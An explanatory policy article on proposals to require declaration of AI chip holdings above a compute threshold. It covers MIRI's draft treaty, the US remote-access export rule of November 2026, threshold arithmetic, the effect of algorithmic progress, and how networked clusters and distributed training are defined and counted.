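# Mandatory declaration of private AI hardware above a compute threshold, and criminal penalties for failing to declare

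## What a hardware declaration regime is

A hardware declaration regime requires anyone who holds more than a fixed amount of AI computing hardware to report it to a public authority. The hardware is mainly AI chips, the specialised processors that companies install by the thousand in data centres to train and run AI models. Under a minimal regime, holders would report little more than the number and location of their chips. Stricter versions would also let officials inspect the site and monitor the chips, and would make hiding them a crime.

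As of early December 2026, no country appears to have a general duty of this kind. The most detailed plan for one comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation that regards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and two other MIRI researchers, relies mainly on tracking chips. Other proposals, and a few laws, use some of the same measures for more modest goals.

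### Why regulators look at hardware

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms and computing power, which specialists shorten to "compute". Data, algorithms and finished models are all files, and anyone who has them can copy them and send them abroad at almost no cost. Chips are physical objects. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, build their case for regulating through hardware on this difference, and they break it down into four properties:

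- Detectability: large-scale training often needs thousands of chips in one data centre, which draws a great deal of electricity.
- Excludability: a government can keep a chip out of someone's hands, which is much harder to do with an algorithm.
- Quantifiability: officials can measure computing power and check an owner's figures against the machines.
- Supply chain concentration: a handful of companies control the main steps of production.

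The supply chain for AI chips is extremely concentrated. Nvidia designs most of them and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates them, on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes, according to MIRI's *Summary* of its draft. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* puts TSMC's share of the most advanced AI chips at about 90%. The chips are also expensive. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, about $31,000 each, so few people own many by accident.

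AI chips may go uncounted even though they are easy to count. Malaysia has attracted many data centres, but on 1 December 2026 its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." Bloomberg's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reports that he had asked the United States for a list of Nvidia's customers in the country. A concentrated industry leaves good sales records, but the sellers hold them, often in another country. A duty to declare would give the information to the government of the country where the chips are.

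A deeper objection is that regulators care about risk, which computing power measures only indirectly. Anthony Aguirre, who favours hardware controls, concedes in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Sastry and colleagues point out that some small, specialised models could be dangerous despite needing little hardware. Better algorithms weaken the link further, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold each year. The case for regulating hardware is therefore strongest for the largest general-purpose models, while they still need thousands of chips.

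### The units

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. The total FLOP of a training run measures how much computation went into the model. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of a chip or group of chips. Total FLOP is like distance travelled, and FLOP/s is like speed. An H100 can perform 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, so in an hour at full speed it completes about 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP.

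Owners hold many different models of chip, so a legal limit needs a common unit. The MIRI draft uses the H100-equivalent, which is the computing capacity of one H100 chip. A chip half as fast as an H100 counts as 0.5, so 32 of them count as 16 H100-equivalents.

American export rules use another unit, Total Processing Performance (TPP), which also takes account of precision, the number of bits in each number that the chip multiplies. The formula is

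TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

where MacTOPS means trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second, without the gains that some chips make by skipping zeros. Each such operation consists of one multiplication and one addition, hence the 2. An H100 performs 494.5 trillion of them per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824. A chip that worked twice as fast on 8-bit numbers would have the same TPP. One coincidence can mislead readers of the MIRI draft, where the figure 15,824 appears in two senses: it is the TPP of a single H100 and also the speed, in trillions of FLOP/s, of sixteen H100s together.

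### Training thresholds and declaration thresholds

A declaration threshold applies to hardware, whatever its owner does with it, while a training threshold limits the total FLOP that goes into one model. Most discussion of AI regulation has been about training thresholds, but they are hard to enforce on their own.

Suppose a law bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft, and a company has 1,000 H100s in a warehouse. The chips would pass the limit in about 12 days at full speed, or a little over three weeks at half speed, which is more realistic. If the authorities do not know about the warehouse, they cannot inspect it, and the company can keep the resulting model to itself.

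A declaration regime adds a duty to declare any holding above 16 H100-equivalents. The company must then report its thousand chips or break the law by keeping them, and an investigator can prove that offence by counting the chips, without reconstructing what they computed. Someone with 16 H100s, the most allowed without a declaration, would need two years at full speed, or four at half speed, to reach 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues rely on this cap on unmonitored speed to make an illegally large run too slow to be worth attempting.

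Their draft also requires official approval for training runs above 10^22 FLOP, which sixteen H100s can reach in about a week. It would ban further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP, which the same chips could reach in two and a half months at full speed. On these numbers, the declaration threshold strongly supports the main ban but gives much less support to the lower limits.

### Declaring, licensing, monitoring and prohibiting

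Proposals often run four kinds of duty together, although they place very different burdens on an owner.

- Declaring means telling the authority what one has. The owner needs no permission and can carry on as before.
- Licensing means obtaining permission first, for instance to buy chips or to start a large training run. The authority can refuse.
- Monitoring means that the authority observes the hardware after the owner has declared it. Chip-use verification, a set of methods for learning what kind of work chips are doing, belongs here.
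- Prohibiting removes the choice altogether, with or without a declaration.

A single regime can contain all four. The MIRI draft bans the largest training runs, requires approval and monitoring for medium-sized ones, and leaves small ones alone. Its hardware rules center on the covered chip cluster, a set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity. States would have to move these clusters into monitored facilities, and nobody could keep one elsewhere. Declaration is only the first step in this process, and mandatory reporting is one way Scher and colleagues expect governments to find the chips, alongside intelligence work and supply-chain records. They reject voluntary registration because some owners would refuse and the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips.

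### Who counts as a private holder

"Private" hardware here means hardware owned by companies, universities or individuals, not by governments. A treaty between rivals could hardly exclude state projects, though, and MIRI's definition of a covered chip cluster has no exception for them.

Companies hold most of the hardware such a rule would cover, but a threshold as low as MIRI's 16 H100-equivalents would also affect research groups. MIRI describes that amount as about the size of the cluster at a well-funded university lab. Ordinary households would fall well below the threshold. By MIRI's estimate, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so a person would need roughly 50 to 160 such computers to reach it.

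A start-up that rents 2,000 H100s from a cloud company for a month owns none of them. If the duty to declare falls on whoever holds the machines, the cloud company declares them and the authority learns nothing about the start-up. To identify such users, a government needs a know-your-customer rule, which requires sellers or cloud providers to identify their customers and report some of them. In a colocation centre, customers install their own servers in someone else's premises. *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, as saying that the operators of such centres "may have limited visibility over the ultimate users". The owner of the chips, the operator of the site and the user can be three separate companies in three countries, and a law that refers only to the "holder" leaves it unclear which of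 them must file.

### From light reporting to a halt

At its mildest, a declaration regime may serve only to tell a government what hardware exists. Sastry and colleagues list an international registry of AI chips among measures that would improve the "visibility" of AI development, but they do not recommend it, and the paper's nineteen contributors disagree about which measures would be desirable. They also warn of leaked commercial secrets and threats to privacy, and advise governments to leave small-scale computing alone.

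The UN Scientific Advisory Board is concerned with relations between rival states. In one model it describes, a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable system, and the company supplying the computing power would verify the notice before granting access. The Board adds that developers' self-reports cannot replace outside checks. Aguirre goes further and wants legal caps on the computation used to train and run AI models, though AI development would continue under them. Aguirre also wants a licensing system with requirements ranging from simple notification to proof of safety before development begins.

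The MIRI draft goes furthest. It would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers can build it safely, but people could keep using existing AI. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to other states and would be the first members of its Executive Council, which would decide by consensus and approve short-notice inspections. Under the Council, a Coalition Technical Body would track chips, verify their use and administer limits on research, and any Council member could veto its decisions. Its Director-General could immediately change the size at which a chip cluster is covered if delay would pose a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist today, and they call their numerical limits best guesses.

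A treaty of this sort binds states, so each state would have to write the duty to declare and the penalty into its own law before it could prosecute a private owner for concealing chips. MIRI also sketches a gradual route to the agreement, in which the two countries first track AI hardware at home and share limited information. A modest national register could therefore be an end in itself or the first step towards a halt. Owners might reasonably want to know which, since they would fill in the same form either way.

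### What is law in late 2026

The closest thing now in force to a duty on holders is an American export control. On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports, issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips, and it took effect three days later. Its main purpose is to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad that they are not allowed to buy. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or certain other countries (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). That is the capacity of about 758 H100s, or 47 times MIRI's limit. Operators cannot avoid the rule by splitting capacity between connected sites (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

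Several features of the rule resemble a declaration regime. Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that overseas data centres serving companies from the restricted countries must identify their end users. The rule also requires a licence for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil; recipients with American headquarters are exempt but must file monthly reports. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that the rule can also cover chips already installed in a foreign data centre if the centre later begins to provide the restricted access. The rule's legal basis is less certain. The Bureau used to advise that selling computing capacity fell outside its export regulations, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes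 the new rule as an apparent expansion of the Bureau's authority.

The data-centre control depends on who the customer is, so it is not a register of hardware. A company with 10,000 H100s has nothing to declare under it if none of its customers are linked to the restricted countries. The United States came closer to a domestic duty to declare with Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which called for reports on large computing clusters, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

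Malaysia has the plan that most resembles a declaration law. According to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026), applicants who want to build data centres would have to disclose the operator, the location and the number of graphics processing units (GPUs, the most common type of AI chip) they bring in. The requirement would cover only GPUs subject to American export controls. The government expects to put its data centre bill before Parliament in 2027. Malaysia's existing controls deal with the movement of chips across its borders. When reporters asked about a company suspected of channelling Nvidia chips to Chinese users, Johari replied that he could not see which law would apply if the company had bought them for its own data centres.

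In the US Congress, the Chip Security Act would require location tracking for exported chips. It has passed a House committee, and Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (2026) notes that a companion version is in the Senate's annual defence bill. The law firm King & Spalding describes two more proposals, one for a public registry of advanced AI models and one for disclosures by data centres. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act carries prison terms of up to 20 years, but Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, mentions no hardware register. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) reports that the bill remains in committee.

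## How a threshold would be set and revised

Because no particular number of AI chips is dangerous to own, regulators who want a declaration threshold have to work backwards from the training run they hope to prevent. They choose a limit on the run's total FLOP and decide how long a secret run would have to take before nobody would bother to attempt it. Those two choices and the speed of a chip determine the threshold number of chips.

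### The calculation

The formula is

N = C / (T × s × u)

where N is the number of chips, C is the training limit in FLOP, T is the time in seconds and s is the speed of one chip in FLOP/s. The last term, u, is utilisation, the share of a chip's top speed that a developer achieves in practice. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory and from each other, and 40% is a reasonable assumption for a well-run job.

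With a limit of 10^24 FLOP and a period of two years (about 6.3 × 10^7 seconds), H100s running at full speed give

N = 10^24 / (6.3 × 10^7 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 1) ≈ 16

which is MIRI's declaration threshold. Turned round, the formula gives the time that sixteen H100s would need to reach each of the training limits in MIRI's draft, here at 16-bit precision.

| Total training computation | At full speed | At 40% utilisation |
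|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 7 days | 18 days |
| 10^23 FLOP | 73 days | 6 months |
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 years | 5 years |

A regulator who assumed 40% utilisation and still wanted a two-year delay could let people keep 40 chips undeclared. Scher and colleagues get the same 7.3 days and two years as the full-speed calculation, but from more plausible assumptions. They assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast, so the two factors cancel out. Their draft also counts every 8-bit operation in full, so a developer who switches to 8-bit numbers reaches the legal limit sooner. At 40% utilisation and 8-bit precision, the five years in the table fall to two and a half.

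The assumed length of a secret run is a matter of judgement. A longer run gives investigators more chances to find it, and AI chips typically last only a few years. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* describes a run of 730 days as unprecedentedly long, but says only that it "might be detected".

An evader may have no reason to run for that long. Suppose training methods become three times as efficient every year and a run has to keep the methods it started with. For any given finishing date, the best strategy is to wait for better methods and train for only the last 1/ln 3 years, or about 11 months. Sixteen H100s at full speed would perform roughly 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP in that time, less than half the amount MIRI would prohibit. So the more likely offender under MIRI's rules is someone who stays below the outright ban but trains without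 the approval required above 10^22 FLOP. An effective ban on research into better methods would remove the reason to wait.

### MIRI's three training limits

The result depends heavily on C, and MIRI's draft contains three possible values for it. The draft bans new training above 10^24 FLOP (the Strict Threshold), limits post-training, or further training of existing models, to 10^23 FLOP, and requires developers to get approval above 10^22 FLOP (the Monitored Threshold).

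MIRI would prefer to set limits on what a model can do, but nobody can reliably tell what a model can do before it exists, and by then it may be too late to contain it. Developers can estimate the FLOP of a training run before they start.

MIRI does not claim to know how much computation superintelligence would take. It set the Strict Threshold slightly below the compute used to train some strong models of 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 (about 3 × 10^24 FLOP) and gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24). A training run at the threshold would cost around a million dollars. MIRI does not regard even the leading models of that time as dangerous in the relevant sense, so the limit includes a deliberate margin. One reason for the margin is that MIRI imagines an agreement taking effect one to two years after its proposal, by which time developers would be able to train more capable models with 10^24 FLOP. Scher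 and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, as a precedent for setting a limit below what states already have.

The limit on post-training deals with models already in circulation. As of mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP each. Many are available for anyone to download, so a government cannot take them back. It can try to stop people from making large improvements to them, and Scher and colleagues set the limit at 10^23 FLOP for that purpose.

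The Monitored Threshold is high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. Models of that size have so far seemed harmless. Inspectors would check that larger runs used only methods on an approved list, and would learn from the results whether AI was improving despite the ban on research.

MIRI calls this a gamble, and it rests on two assumptions. The first is that 10^24 FLOP is too little to produce superintelligence with the methods known when the agreement begins. The second is that 10^22 FLOP is too little even with methods that someone develops illegally afterwards. Sixteen undeclared chips, running at full speed with no inspector present, could perform about 5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. This makes the second assumption riskier, because for anyone holding those chips it has to be true of about fifty times as much compute.

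### The levels on offer

The lowest proposed threshold comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues for an international halt. The book's website carries *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier relative of the MIRI draft that also uses 16 H100-equivalents. According to a note, this is twice the "clearly-safe limit" in the book, so the book's figure is eight.

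Executive Order 14110, whose reporting duty no longer applies, set its threshold for computing clusters at 10^20 FLOP/s. That is about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, or half as many at 8-bit. Some bills instead use a data centre's electrical capacity, with thresholds of 20 or 50 megawatts. The table converts these into chips on the assumption that each H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling. Its costs are based on the 2025 price of about $31,000 a chip, and its times are based on 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation.

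| Line | H100-equivalents | Cost of the chips | Time to 10^24 FLOP at the line | Who would cross it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | 8 | $250,000 | 10 years | A university laboratory with two servers |
| MIRI | 16 | $500,000 | 5 years | A well-funded laboratory, or a start-up with its own servers |
| 20 megawatts | about 14,000 | $450 million | 2 days | A cloud provider with a mid-sized AI data centre |
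| 50 megawatts | about 36,000 | $1.1 billion | 20 hours | A large cloud provider or AI company |
| Executive Order 14110 | about 101,000 | $3.2 billion | 7 hours | The owners of the very largest sites |

Hobbyists fall below every threshold in the table, at least with today's equipment, since matching even eight H100s would take dozens of home computers. Laboratories are more likely to reach the lower thresholds. H100s commonly come in servers of eight, so the two lowest thresholds equal one server and two. Both drafts cover only holdings above 16 H100s, so a laboratory could keep two such servers without declaring them, but adding a third in the same building would bring it under the rules.

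A start-up that owned 64 H100s would have to declare them under MIRI's threshold but under none of the three higher ones. A small cloud provider with 5,000 H100s at one site would also fall below both power-based thresholds, although its chips could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about six days. No threshold in the table falls between 16 and 14,000 H100s, but the American export rule of November 2026 uses a limit in that range, equal to about 758 H100s.

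Higher thresholds are much easier to enforce. Scher and colleagues believe that investigators could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips, and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. They chose a threshold of 16 chips partly because lower ones would be less and less feasible, but they say it might have to fall to eight. MIRI concedes that a cluster of 16 H100s "probably isn't reliably monitorable". A government that wants to stop runs of 10^24 FLOP therefore needs a threshold so low that it may fail to find many of the people who exceed it.

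A high hardware threshold can be sensible if a government wants to know only about the largest projects, but it has to be consistent with any threshold for reporting training runs. Executive Order 14110 also required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and a cluster just under its hardware threshold could have reached that total in about a month at 40% utilisation. A developer could therefore have had to report a model but not the cluster that trained it.

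### Is sixteen far too low?

In an online discussion of the MIRI draft, one reader argued that the threshold was much stricter than necessary. The reader put the largest training runs of the time at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and calculated that sixteen H100s at 50% utilisation would need nearly 2,000 years to repeat one, far longer than any halt would last. Since those runs had not caused a catastrophe, the reader reasoned, a law could safely allow somewhat more hardware. If methods became ten times as efficient and the aim was to keep the most advanced models 50 years away, the reader would accept about 64 H100s. The reader also noted that sixteen chips have too little memory to train a model of that size.

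MIRI replied that the disagreement was mostly about the training limit. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP is 500 times larger than MIRI's draft would allow. MIRI also recommended assuming 8-bit precision, which would cut the 2,000 years to about 1,000.

The reply explains where the number comes from, but not whether 10^24 is the right limit. The reader has a point about the evidence, because MIRI agrees that the leading models are not yet dangerous in the relevant sense. MIRI argues for the lower figure because of what might happen later. A 500-fold margin would last less than six years if efficiency improved threefold a year, and less than three years if it improved tenfold a year.

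### How a fixed line ages

Algorithmic progress reduces the computation needed to train a model to a given ability level. This makes a fixed hardware threshold weaker every year, because hardware below it can be used to train more capable models. The size of the effect is very uncertain.

The older estimates are fairly close together. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay revised in February 2026, collects three that imply gains of roughly three to four times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports central estimates of four to eight times from Meta's LLaMA models, with ranges from no improvement to tenfold.

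MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives much higher figures. It uses models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate how quickly the training computation needed to match a given score on a benchmark index has fallen. For each score, it fits a line through the models that reached that score with record-low training computation. The median of these lines implies a 16-fold gain per year, and an average with subjective weights implies a 60-fold gain. The post forecasts a gain of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

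Lines of this kind often rest on only a few models. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay from Epoch AI, the researcher Anson Ho notes that the method has sometimes produced absurd estimates of progress, such as 30,000 times a year. Developers also tune models to do well on benchmarks, which can exaggerate progress. Ho's best guess, which includes improvements made after initial training, is about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

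The differences between these estimates become very large over three years. The table shows how the effect of a threshold fixed at 16 H100-equivalents would change if people with that much hardware could use every improvement.

| Yearly gain | Gain over three years | 16 H100s could then do the work of | Line needed to keep the original protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 27 times | 432 H100s | 0.6 H100-equivalents |
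| 10 times | 1,000 times | 16,000 H100s | 0.016 |
| 60 times | 216,000 times | 3.5 million H100s | 0.00007 |

Even at the lowest of these rates, the threshold would have to fall below a single H100 within three years. After about three and a half years, it would reach the level of a powerful home computer, which MIRI estimates at about a third of an H100. At a rate of tenfold a year, it would reach that level in about 20 months. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they think it would be wrong to try. This is largely why they also want to ban research into better training methods. Their declaration threshold can stay where it is only if that ban works.

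But the table may overstate the danger from small clusters. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested whether algorithmic improvements help small training runs as much as large ones. An earlier study had estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed modern features from a small model one at a time and measured how much more computation it needed to perform equally well. These features accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and adding other improvements from the literature brought the total to less than 100-fold, or at most about 1.5-fold a year.

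They found that most of the missing gain came from improvements that matter more as runs get bigger. The most important was the transformer, the design behind current language models, which replaced an older design, the LSTM. In their experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with computation. Measured on a logarithmic scale, the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data accounted for 88% of the gain they could explain at 2023 levels of computation. If this pattern is general, large developers have benefited more from algorithmic progress than small ones.

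For a 16-chip line this is only partly reassuring. The experiments used at most about 10^18 FLOP, and sixteen H100s can perform hundreds of thousands of times as much in a year. At 10^23 FLOP, which sixteen H100s could reach in under three months, Epoch AI calculates that the study's extrapolated gain is 2.23 times a year. At that rate, what a fixed line permits would still grow 11-fold over three years. The figure is shaky because it extends the experiments across five orders of magnitude and leaves out most of the gains from better data.

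Better data may explain much of the recent progress, and some of it comes from distillation, in which developers train a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with about 3% of its training computation. Someone with sixteen chips could do the same with a freely available model. This would mostly help them catch up with existing models, and it is less clear that it would help them surpass them all. MIRI's draft includes methods of selecting and generating data in the research it restricts.

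### Cheaper chips and the cost of running models

Hardware progress undermines a fixed threshold in a different way. When a limit is set in H100-equivalents, each faster chip counts for more, so an owner may keep fewer of them. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it supplies for Google, at about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, with a combined capacity of 2 million H100-equivalents. Each was therefore worth about 2.5 H100s, so seven would cross MIRI's threshold.

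As computing power becomes cheaper, more people will be able to afford enough of it to cross the threshold. If the price of a given speed halved every two and a half years, computing power equal to 16 H100s, which cost $500,000 in 2025, would cost $125,000 by 2030. More small companies and university departments would have to file, even if their work was no riskier than before. Regulators would then face demands to raise the threshold to spare ordinary users, while algorithmic progress gave them reason to lower it.

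A threshold set in megawatts would loosen as chips improve, because newer chips do more work per watt and a site can add capacity without using more electricity. If chips became twice as efficient, a site could run about 28,000 H100-equivalents under a 20-megawatt threshold without declaring them.

Chips are used for inference, which means running a finished model, as well as for training. A single request takes very little computation, but *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, notes that a widely used model can eventually consume several orders of magnitude more in use than it did in training. Some newer models can also perform better without more training by working through a problem at length before they answer. A training threshold doesn't count computation spent on inference, but a declaration threshold at least covers the hardware, whatever its owners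 use it for.

The threshold would do little about inference below it. Sixteen H100s have a combined 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a model with 600 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training) at one byte each. If a model of that size were dangerous merely to run, anyone with a copy could run it on undeclared chips. Scher and colleagues accept that their framework concentrates on training and that controls on inference would be more invasive. They want development to stop before such a model exists.

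### Is computing power the right thing to measure?

Sara Hooker makes the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that how computation relates to risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that policymakers overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. MIRI cites her paper on several weaknesses of its own approach, including that developers can improve a model after its initial training and that there are no settled rules for counting FLOP.

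Training thresholds do have a counting problem. Estimates usually include only the final training run, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, whereas the European Union's AI Act counts all the compute used to improve a model before release, including compute used to generate artificial training data. The same model could therefore exceed the limit under one method but not the other. Hardware is easier to count, because a chip's speed is a published specification and does not depend on how the developer used it. But this helps only with measuring a holding. Whoever chose the number of chips still had to start from a guess about which training runs are dangerous, so Hooker's main criticism applies to declaration thresholds too.

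Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler (2024) defend training thresholds as a first filter. They would use computation to identify models that deserve a closer look, but not as the sole basis for deciding what precautions a developer must take. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* takes a similar view and adds that any threshold needs a mechanism for updating it. It also gives an example that supports both defenders and critics of thresholds. Early versions of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could do almost no arithmetic, and then performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. More computation brought a new ability, but nobody had a formula for when it would arrive. Some researchers dispute that such jumps are real and attribute them to how the tests are scored.

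*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) asked experts how far they agreed with 98 statements and also consulted the public. Participants generally wanted several types of threshold for different purposes, but disagreed about what role training computation should play.

A compute threshold works well as a filter for a register that only requires owners to fill in a form. A crude measure then does little harm, and officials can ignore the holdings that turn out to be unimportant. Under MIRI's draft, chips above the threshold must go into a monitored facility. An owner who faced that, or prosecution for failing to declare, could fairly ask for better evidence that the hardware was dangerous.

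### Raising and lowering the line

American export controls on high-performance computers offer a precedent for a compute threshold that needed repeated revision. The government set the limits in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). As ordinary business computers became faster, they reached limits that officials had meant for supercomputers. The Clinton administration announced higher limits in 1993, 1995 and 1999, and raised them several more times in 2000 and January 2001. For civilian buyers in a group of countries that included China and Russia, the limit rose from 7,000 MTOPS under the 1995 policy to 12,300 in 1999 and 85,000 in January 2001.

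Those changes all went in the direction manufacturers wanted, and industry pressure helped to speed them up. A declaration threshold for AI chips would probably have to come down, at least if algorithmic progress continued, and each cut would bring in owners who previously had nothing to report. Industry pressure would then work against the cuts.

If legislators write the threshold into a statute, only another statute can change it. That gives owners stability and leaves the decision to elected politicians, but at tenfold progress a year, a 12-month delay would make the threshold ten times too high. An agency can act much faster where the statute lets it set the threshold. The November 2026 export rule, for example, took effect within days. Legislators can also deliberately slow an agency down, as Congress did in 1997 when it required a 180-day wait before the president could relax the computer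 limits.

MIRI's emergency procedure is faster still, because the Director-General can act at once. But every member of the Executive Council must consent to keep the change beyond thirty days, so either the United States or China could let a lower threshold lapse. Under the If Anyone Builds It draft, a fifteen-member council would try for 24 hours to reach consensus and then decide by majority vote. No single state could block the change, but the United States and China might be less willing to join as a result.

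In either system, if negotiators fail to agree on a new threshold, the old one returns, and it allows more than it did when it was chosen. A formula that lowered the threshold automatically each year would avoid this, but the negotiators would first have to agree on a rate of progress, and estimates range from about 3 to 60 times a year.

A rapid change would be hardest on owners just below the old limit. If the limit fell from 16 H100-equivalents to eight overnight, a laboratory with 12 H100s would suddenly hold an undeclared cluster. A state that enforced the limit with criminal penalties would need to give that laboratory notice and time to comply, partly offsetting the speed that the emergency procedure was meant to provide.

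## Which machines are counted together

A threshold of 16 H100-equivalents can be applied only if the law specifies which chips to count together. A thousand H100s in one hall are clearly a single holding. If they are spread over a hundred towns, whether they count as one depends on whether the law groups chips by location, network connection, workload or owner.

### MIRI's definition

Scher and colleagues define a covered chip cluster as "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s. Chips form a networked cluster if they meet any one of three tests:

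- Co-location: the chips are physically in the same place.
- Bandwidth: the connections between separate machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second (Gbit/s).
- Joint work: the chips are "networked to perform workloads together".

The co-location test depends only on where the chips are, so they count together even if they are unconnected or switched off. If four university departments share a building and each has one eight-chip H100 server, together they have a covered cluster of 32 chips, although no single department exceeds the limit. The draft does not specify whether two neighbouring buildings on a campus count as one place.

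The bandwidth test is meant for machines that are further apart but joined by very fast links. Its wording is awkward because it adds the speeds of the links together. Thirty machines with 1 Gbit/s links might exceed 25 Gbit/s as a group, even though each link is slow.

The joint-work test has no minimum speed or maximum distance, and it isn't limited to AI. Folding@home, for example, simulates proteins for drug research on volunteers' home computers, whose graphics cards are networked to perform a workload together. Because the draft counts GPUs as AI chips, a literal reading would make the whole project one covered cluster and require the volunteers' cards to be moved into monitored facilities.

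The opening words are even looser, because "set of AI chips" also describes seventeen H100s owned by seventeen people who don't know each other. Scher and colleagues must intend something narrower, since another article of the draft allows smaller stockpiles to stay where they are as long as nobody combines them. Diplomats can accept that ambiguity, but a criminal statute would need tighter wording.

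### Why 25 gigabits per second

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that 25 Gbit/s was chosen because it is slower than the connections between AI servers but faster than almost any internet connection outside a data centre. The average American household downloads at about 0.3 Gbit/s, while modern data centres use links of 400 Gbit/s or more. MIRI researcher Robi Rahman notes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) that the US Commerce Department's earlier proposed rule under Executive Order 14110 covered only clusters connected at more than 300 Gbit/s.

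The limit therefore separates data centres from homes and offices, but it is much worse at separating training from other work. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) measured the traffic between two small servers. Ordinary training runs averaged 2 to 3 gigabytes per second (16 to 24 Gbit/s), just under MIRI's limit. When the servers ran finished models, traffic stayed below one megabyte per second once the models had loaded.

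Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest telling the two apart with a limit of 1 to 10 megabits per second (Mbit/s), at least 2,500 times lower than MIRI's. Inspectors could impose such a cap inside a monitored data centre. But legislators could not solve the problem by writing so low a limit into a legal definition, because the average American home uploads at 57 Mbit/s and almost every household with broadband would count as networked.

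### Training across many sites

Chips that train a model together have to keep their copies of it synchronized. Each chip processes some of the data, makes a small change to the model's parameters, and shares that change with the others. This happens several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Home internet connections are far too slow for this. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take 5,000 years to train at 60 Mbit/s.

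Distributed training makes the exchanges less frequent and smaller. In the best-known method, DiLoCo (short for distributed low-communication), each site trains its own copy of the model independently for a while, then combines its changes with the other sites' changes. Epoch AI reports that sites can go up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. When Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried the method on their two servers, total traffic fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes.

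The copies of the model at different sites diverge between exchanges, and averaging them wastes some of the work. Training at eight sites instead of one is like losing a third of the computation. By a rough extrapolation from Epoch AI, 10,000 sites would need six times as much computation as a single data centre to produce an equally good model.

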